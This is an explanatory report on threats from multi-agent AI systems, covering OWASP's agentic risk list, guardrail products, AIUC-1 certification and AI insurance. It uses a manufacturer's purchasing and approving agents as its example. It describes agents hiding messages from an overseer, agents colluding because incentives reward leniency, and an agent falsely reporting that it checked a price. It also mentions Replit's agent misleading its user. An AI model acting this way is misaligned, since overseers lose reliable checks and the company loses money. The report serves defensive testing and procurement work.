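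Agents might also hide the meaning of their messages. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer to another model 26 percent of the time. GPT-4 is now old, and the experimenters had told it to hide the messages, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents would do this unprompted.

In the hospital simulation, colluding groups succeeded more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared resources. The manufacturer's approving agent similarly controls the money, so it deserves the closest monitoring. Nakamura and colleagues also found that auditing the private channel and verifying agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion.

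### What the lists offer

In August 2025, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* compared 17 types of threat with OWASP's guide to systems of several agents. It classed ten as "not covered" and seven as partly covered. Four of the 17 fit the manufacturer especially well:

| Proposed threat | OWASP's guide in August 2025 | How it could occur at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
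| Trust misuse between legitimate agents | Partly covered | The purchasing agent reports that it checked a price when it didn't |
| Emergent collusion | Partly covered | The approving agent accepts everything because both agents score better |
| Affective prompt framing | Not covered | A confident tone persuades the approving agent |
| Delegation pressure | Not covered | The purchasing agent resubmits a refused proposal as an order |

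OWASP's coverage of trust misuse included deception by compromised or impersonated agents, but not misreporting by an agent in its proper role. Signature and permission checks cannot detect such misreporting, because the agent is authentic and authorized to send the message.

OWASP's Top 10 for agents has since included some of these risks, with collusion and concealment under ASI10 and spreading errors under ASI08, though the overlap doesn't show that OWASP took these ideas from the proposal. Misreporting between agents still has no entry of its own. The closest example in ASI10 is Replit's agent, which misled its user rather than another agent. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) covers a person believing a confident agent, but not one agent believing another.

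*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, lists collusion as a high-severity hazard that is hard to identify. It gives three countermeasures: isolation, signed messages and "quorum checks (future)". A quorum check requires several agents to agree before an action goes ahead.

These countermeasures work better against an attack than against the framework's own example of collusion, in which two shopping assistants recommend each other's vendors because both benefit. Signed messages wouldn't stop the assistants, since neither is an impostor. Isolation would help only if they needed to communicate to collude.

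A quorum's value depends on how independent its members are. If the manufacturer added a second approving agent with a 5 percent error rate and errors independent of the first agent's, the new agent would catch at least 19 of every 20 bad proposals that the first one missed. A copy of the first agent might catch almost none of them. If the manufacturer rewarded all three agents for fast payment, the new agent would also have a reason to agree with the others.

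The framework by Ghosh and colleagues names collusion but provides no test for it. They leave detection to future work and say that their measures can't yet assess deceptive behaviour. They offer more against attacks on content. In 2,200 trials on a research assistant, their defences cut the success rate of harmful requests from 24 to 3.7 percent.

The table compares four existing entries with the three explanations for the repair bill. The judgements rest on the published descriptions.

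| Entry | Attacker coordinates the agents | Incentives reward coordination | Agents share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Yes, if the attacker forges or alters messages | No | No |
| ASI08, Cascading Failures | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, but doesn't make the second check independent |
| ASI10, Rogue Agents | Yes, but mainly after someone notices | Names it, without a specific test | No |
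| US agencies' practice of limiting communication between agents | Closes unintended channels | Helps only if the agents need such a channel | No |

The last entry would have been highly relevant to OpenAI's agents, but it helps the manufacturer less because the purchasing agent has to send proposals to the approving agent. Limiting those proposals to a few fields, as suggested under least privilege, would help more. Rewriting messages to remove hidden signals is another option, but according to the proposed OWASP extension, this can also remove context the receiving agent needs.

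### Testing the agents together

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that safety tests of single agents can't predict collusion or cascading failures. Testing small groups may be enough for some purposes, though. Tan and colleagues used the behaviour of pairs to predict the collusion rate of groups of up to 16, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. Larger groups mostly colluded more than predicted. The manufacturer has only two agents, so it can test the whole system with few resources.

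The company could start by measuring how independent the approving agent is. Staff first write 200 bad proposals, and the approving agent accepts ten, or 5 percent. The company then has the purchasing agent process about 4,000 old invoices with known correct payments, and collects 200 bad proposals that the agent produces itself. If the approving agent accepts 80 of those, its true miss rate in this system is 40 percent. With 18 bad proposals a month, about seven would get through, compared with fewer than one at the 5 percent rate from the staff-written test.

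The company can't tell the cause from this gap alone, because the second set may contain harder invoices. It can investigate by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the same 200 invoices.

| Change | Likely explanation if fewer bad payments get through |
|---|---|
| Remove suspicious text from the invoices | An attacker's instructions influenced the agents |
| Stop scoring the agents on invoices paid | Incentives rewarded leniency |
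| Hide the purchasing agent's written reason | The reason persuaded the approving agent, whoever or whatever shaped it |
| Run the approving agent on another model | The agents shared an error |

Even if nothing changes in the last test, the models may still share an error, because different models can miss the same problems. An employee should read a sample of the bad proposals that both models accepted. If the employee easily sees what is wrong, the invoices weren't too hard to judge, and the company needs a check that doesn't rely on a language model.

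The proposed OWASP extension suggests further tests for groups of agents, such as deliberately delaying or corrupting their messages, or letting them interact for 100 steps while analysts look for anything unexpected. The manufacturer could use a long run to check whether the approving agent asks fewer questions over time. The run should include known bad proposals throughout, since fewer questions might only mean that the purchasing agent had improved.

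The incentive is the easiest thing to change. The company could score the approving agent on the planted errors it catches, instead of rewarding it for payments made on time, and penalize it for refusing valid invoices. Without the penalty, the agent could get a perfect score by refusing every invoice.

The manufacturer should repeat the paired test whenever OpenAI updates the model. Both agents run on it, so one update can change both the proposals and how they are checked.

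## From list to controls, products and certificates

A company that can't run such tests itself can buy a product, or choose a supplier, that someone has checked against a published list. Vendors match their features to the list's entries, testers write cases for them, auditors ask for evidence, and insurers decide which of the risks they will cover. Each group interprets the entries, so their meaning can change at each step. Showing that people use a list is also much easier than showing that using it prevents losses.

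### Vendors and testers adopt the list

OWASP publishes a guide that matches security products to the risks on its list, and updates it two or three times a year from products that people submit. According to ReversingLabs, the first edition listed fewer than 30 products and the current one lists nearly 200. The growth shows that the list has become a common way to describe a product, but not that the products work. It also doesn't show that vendors built them because of OWASP, since a vendor can submit a product it already sold.

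GoDaddy, a domain name registrar, provides better evidence of influence. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that it put OWASP's proposal for an agent naming service into production. In that case a specific document led to working software, though the proposal is separate from the Top 10.

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) presented free software that checks an agent's actions before they run. Microsoft calls it the first toolkit to address all ten of OWASP's agentic risks. The company says it mapped each risk to the toolkit's capabilities when OWASP published the list, but also says the alignment was "by design". The list may therefore have shaped the toolkit, or Microsoft may have matched existing features to the list afterwards.

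The mapping lists at least one feature for each entry but doesn't report how often any feature stops the risk. For memory poisoning (ASI06), the feature is a majority vote among several models. The vote could catch an error by one model, but if every model receives the same false note about a supplier's bank account, they may all give the same wrong answer. For Rogue Agents (ASI10), the toolkit isolates agents, lowers their trust scores when they behave badly, and has an automatic kill switch. But a purchasing agent that quietly overpaid a genuine supplier might never do anything that lowers its score.

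Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* matches the same list to other products. For ASI10, it notes that agents built in Copilot Studio can't change their own logic unless someone republishes them, and that another product detects compromised agents. Both protections are sensible, but an agent can deceive its employer without being compromised or changing its own logic. Two Microsoft teams have matched ASI10 to quite different defences.

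Developers of test suites also interpret the list. Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, gives three example scenarios for ASI10, and all three begin with an attack, such as an attacker impersonating an approval agent. Its suggested tests include one for misaligned goals, but the two strategies it suggests both pressure a model to break its rules. A company could run the whole ASI10 suite and learn little about whether its agent would misbehave without such pressure.

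People who don't build agents also use the list. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, uses its categories, ASI01 to ASI10, as the shared vocabulary for a paper on testing agents. There is less evidence that buyers demand coverage of the listed risks, and most of it comes from vendors and commentators.

### What two systems mean by "covered"

*SingGuard-NSFA* reports covering six entries in OWASP's agentic list, and SentinelAgent claims full coverage of nine. A buyer who compared only these totals would choose SentinelAgent.

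SingGuard-NSFA's guardrail checks one piece of text at a time, so its developers left out risks that can't be recognised from a single text, such as cascading failures, which involve several agents, and supply-chain weaknesses, which lie in the system's components. A risk counts as "covered" here if the guardrail has a category for it, regardless of how well it detects attacks. On samples adapted from five outside benchmarks, the largest model had an F1 score of 91 percent, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

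*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a way to control how one agent hands work to another. An ordinary program, not a language model, issues a signed token for each handover. The token lists what the receiving agent may do, and an agent can never pass on more authority than it received. The program checks each task against the user's original request, blocks any tool call that isn't on the token's list, then checks that the result is of a permitted type.

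Patil rates SentinelAgent against ASI01 to ASI10, but the names in that table often differ from OWASP's.

| OWASP's entry | SingGuard-NSFA | Patil's name for the same number | Patil's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Covered | Goal Hijacking | Partial |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Covered | Tool Misuse | Full |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Covered | Privilege Escalation | Full |
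| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Not covered | Uncontrolled Autonomy | Full |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Covered | Cascading Hallucination | Full |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Covered | Memory Poisoning | Detect and prevent |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Not covered | Unsafe Code Generation | Full |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Not covered | Identity Spoofing | Full |
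| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Covered | Inadequate Sandboxing | Full |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Not covered | Insufficient Logging | Full |

Six of the ten names refer to different risks from OWASP's. SentinelAgent's "full" coverage of ASI10 means that an investigator can trace an action back through every handover to the person who started the task. This is useful, and it addresses something close to the risk of untraceable actions in OWASP's older taxonomy, but it doesn't stop or detect a rogue agent. The total of nine is also generous, since the table rates only eight entries as full.

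Some of Patil's risks do appear in OWASP's list under other numbers. Unsafe Code Generation resembles ASI05, for instance, and Uncontrolled Autonomy is the closest to Rogue Agents. SentinelAgent deals with uncontrolled autonomy by restricting tool calls and cutting off a chain of agents once it detects a violation, which would limit what a rogue agent could do. But no row in the table lists a risk similar to supply-chain weaknesses or a person's misplaced trust in an agent.

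In a benchmark of 516 scenarios, SentinelAgent stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 harmless ones. These results also call for caution, because Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges building each attack category so that one of the system's checks could catch it. Against skilfully reworded attacks, the check on the agent's intentions caught only 13 percent by itself, though the other checks caught the rest.

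Patil also concedes that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted tool, produced a permitted type of result and came with an innocent description of its purpose. The inflated $8,900 repair bill meets these conditions because the purchasing agent may propose payments, the approving agent may approve them, and nothing in the proposal looks suspicious. Patil leaves collusion through hidden channels as an open problem and assumes at least one agent in every chain is honest.

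SingGuard-NSFA would probably miss the repair bill too, because the text contains nothing malicious. But its developers say ASI10 is outside their scope, so a buyer knows to look for another defence. That makes their claim to cover six risks more useful than Patil's claim to cover nine.

### Which entries FINOS uses

The AI governance framework from FINOS, the finance foundation, references six of OWASP's ten entries: ASI01, ASI04, ASI05, ASI06, ASI07 and ASI09. It leaves out Tool Misuse (ASI02), Privilege Abuse (ASI03), Cascading Failures (ASI08) and Rogue Agents (ASI10).

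FINOS may cover those four risks under its own headings, so the missing references don't prove that its framework ignores them. But a bank can't assume that following FINOS means covering the OWASP list. FINOS and SingGuard-NSFA each reference six entries, and four of those are the same. A bank that used both would find eight of the ten entries referenced in at least one of them, but ASI08 and ASI10 would still be missing.

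### A certificate for agents

A certificate should be better evidence than a vendor's own table because someone else has examined the agent. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures them. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser writes that the standard has more than 50 controls, which are mapped to ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list and cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, society, and data and privacy.

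An outside auditor reviews a company's controls every year, and AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter. Schellman was the first accredited auditor. BSI, another certification firm, audits operational controls under the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company that already has AI governance in place may need five to ten weeks to become certified.

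The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, runs the STAR Registry, where providers of cloud and AI services document their security controls. Many buyers already use the registry, and since June 2026 a listed company that has passed AIUC-1 can add a trustmark to its entry. dennisahking, in *Agentic AI gets a trust mark. Does it mean anything?*, argues that this gives purchasing teams something firmer than a vendor's own claims. However, the Alliance is one of the contributors to AIUC-1, so the listing isn't an independent assessment of the standard.

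Zeltser raises three problems:

- AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit includes.
- The vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.
- AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible.

Zeltser compares the third to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes an insured loss. That is a fair point, but it applies only to customers who buy the insurance and to losses the policy covers.

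The controls also vary in what they require. CompliancePoint summarizes the society section as requiring companies to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society sections, so a buyer should ask what testing supports those documents. OWASP's crosswalk, described earlier, identified eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or wider requirements.

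The manufacturer would therefore learn something from a certificate, but less than it might expect from the trustmark. A certificate for a supplier's agent that answers customers' questions wouldn't cover a purchasing agent built on the same platform. It also wouldn't show how two agents behave together unless the audit had included both.

### What insurers say they will cover

Risk lists have more direct financial consequences in insurance than in auditing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, which describes the market in May 2026, reports that insurers use the OWASP and MITRE catalogues as evidence when deciding whom to insure. Its examples are AIUC, Armilla (a specialist insurer) and HSB (part of the reinsurer Munich Re).

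The study compares 55 threats, including all ten of OWASP's agentic entries, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people separately judged each of the 1,430 pairs and then discussed their disagreements. "Silent" means a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes the loss, so the outcome would depend on disputed wording.

| Public position | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
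|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| None found | 969 | 67.8% | Not applicable |

The study generally counted a risk as covered if a product page named it, without seeing the contract, so it treats the 52.7 percent as an upper limit on actual coverage. It counts AIUC's policy as covering 44 of the 55 threats, more than any other product. A single exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley removes coverage for 39 threats.

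The cause of a loss could matter to the manufacturer as much as its size, because it could determine which insurance policy applies. If hidden text in an email redirected the $9,400, the company might claim under its cyber policy, but the insurer might dispute whether a prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer. If the agent guessed the account number, there was no intruder, and the company might need a policy that covers failures by AI agents. It should ask its insurer about both cases in writing before the agents pay anyone.

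If many companies use the same model and it fails, they may all file insurance claims at once. The study found that no insurer in its sample has solved this problem. It is the same problem as the two agents with a shared blind spot, but on a much larger scale, and a better certificate for each company wouldn't remove it.

Some evidence suggests that insurance cover doesn't follow harm. The study summarises a companion paper that compared the same 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as conditions change, was covered by seven insurance products but had no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, was covered by three. Drift may go unreported, since people rarely announce that a model has become slightly worse. Even so, a company shouldn't judge how common a risk is by how many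 insurance products cover it.

### The argument over checklists

Critics of checklists say that people put their effort into whatever an auditor can see. The manufacturer's log might satisfy an auditor even though nobody reads it. Comparing repair bills with the hours worked would do more to prevent losses, but it takes judgement and produces no tidy record.

Insurance products and audits can also fall behind as risk lists change. OWASP published a separate list of risks from agents' add-on skills in March 2026, and by May none of the insurance products in the study had been reworded to match. ATLAS has monthly releases, so an annual audit could be up to 12 versions behind by the next one. AIUC's quarterly tests shorten that delay only if AIUC also updates the tests.

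The most serious complaint is that passing an assessment can replace thinking about security. The retailer Target passed an assessment under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within weeks, thieves broke into its network using a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers. The case shows that a recent pass is weak evidence that a company will withstand an imminent attack. The assessment may have prevented other attacks, though, and one case can't show that the standard failed in general.

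OWASP's older list for web applications also has a mixed record. Injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a form or web address, ranked first in 2010, 2013 and 2017 and third in 2021. Developers had known how to prevent it for years, so naming the risk wasn't enough to eliminate it. The fall to third doesn't prove that the list worked either, because a ranking only compares risks with one another. Injection could become rarer and still rank first if other risks declined faster.

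Comparing certified companies with others wouldn't show whether certification prevents breaches, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose careful companies have a 2 percent chance of a breach each year and careless ones 8 percent, and the certificate itself changes nothing. If 80 percent of certified companies are careful, their breach rate is 3.2 percent. If only 30 percent of the others are careful, their rate is 6.2 percent. Certification would seem to cut the breach rate by almost half, even though it prevented no breaches. A better study would follow similar companies before and after some of them had to adopt a standard for reasons unrelated to their own security.

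The case for checklists depends less on such statistics. A small company with no security specialist is unlikely to think of poisoned memory or of forged messages between agents without a list. OWASP's list gave even the manufacturer several specific changes to make. Microsoft's toolkit is free, and a small team can start with one part of it. A common list also lets a buyer ask five vendors the same question and compare their answers, if the vendors all mean the same thing by ASI10.

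How much a checklist helps a company depends on what the company would do without it. Even an incomplete checklist is a clear gain if the company would otherwise do nothing. But if it would have studied its own invoices and asked how money could go missing, the checklist may distract it from that better method. The company can avoid most of this distraction by starting with its own list of losses, as in the gap measurement described earlier.

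### How to judge a claim of coverage

A buyer can test a vendor's claim of coverage by asking for five things: the entry, the test, the result, the owner, and the risks the vendor declares out of scope. Suppose a vendor offers the manufacturer a software product that monitors both agents and "covers all ten OWASP agentic risks". The manufacturer starts with ASI10 because vendors interpret that entry most freely.

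| Ask for | Vendor's first answer | Answer the manufacturer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | "Rogue agents" | ASI10 in the list of December 2025, including agents that nobody has attacked |
| Test | "Regular red-teaming" | 100 recorded cases, of which 80 begin with a malicious prompt and 20 have no attacker |
| Result | "97 percent detection" | All 80 attacks and 17 of the other 20, with false alarms on 2 percent of normal invoices |
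| Owner | "The platform responds automatically" | The software raises an alert within a minute, and a named finance employee can stop payments |
| Out of scope | "Nothing" | Inflated prices, undelivered goods, and collusion between agents |

The manufacturer should ask for the entry's full name and definition as well as its number. That question alone would have revealed the mismatch in SentinelAgent's table. The buyer can then ask about the Replit incident.

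The vendor's 97 percent test result comes mostly from attacks, but the 20 other cases matter more to the manufacturer. The manufacturer should ask who wrote those cases, which model the agents used, and whether the test included two agents working together. If the vendor wrote the cases, the test still has some value, but the manufacturer should add its own, which could include the bad proposals its agents produced in the paired test described earlier.

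Detecting 17 of 20 cases is a detection rate of 85 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 95 percent. The false alarm rate of 2 percent looks manageable, since it means eight false alarms a month on 400 invoices a month. At 20 percent, the finance team would get 80 a month and would probably stop reading them carefully.

Even an alert within a minute would come after the money had left, so the manufacturer could hold each payment for an hour, a delay suppliers would hardly notice. The manufacturer also needs a second person who can stop payments when the first is on holiday. If the vendor promises to respond to alerts itself, the contract should state how fast and during which hours.

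The vendor's second answer, on what is out of scope, is more valuable than its first because the manufacturer can use it to see which of its own safeguards it still needs, such as the price and delivery checks and the random inspection of repair bills. If the vendor insists that nothing is out of scope, the manufacturer can ask what the software would do about the $8,900 repair bill.

After these questions, the manufacturer can record the claim as "tested against attacks, weakly tested without an attacker, not tested for collusion". This is less impressive than "covers all ten", but it shows the finance director what the company would be paying for. If most of the likely losses are out of scope, the company may do better to spend the money on the price and delivery checks.

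A buyer can ask the same five questions about a certificate, and Zeltser suggests a few additions. The buyer should find out exactly which agent, tools, model version and data the audit covered, and ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The buyer should also ask whether the vendor holds ISO 42001, a certificate for how an organisation manages AI, because AIUC-1 covers only the agent.

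The manufacturer should put the vendor's answers in the contract and state which versions of the list and the product they cover. Otherwise the vendor could replace the model behind its software next month and still truthfully say that the product had passed its tests.
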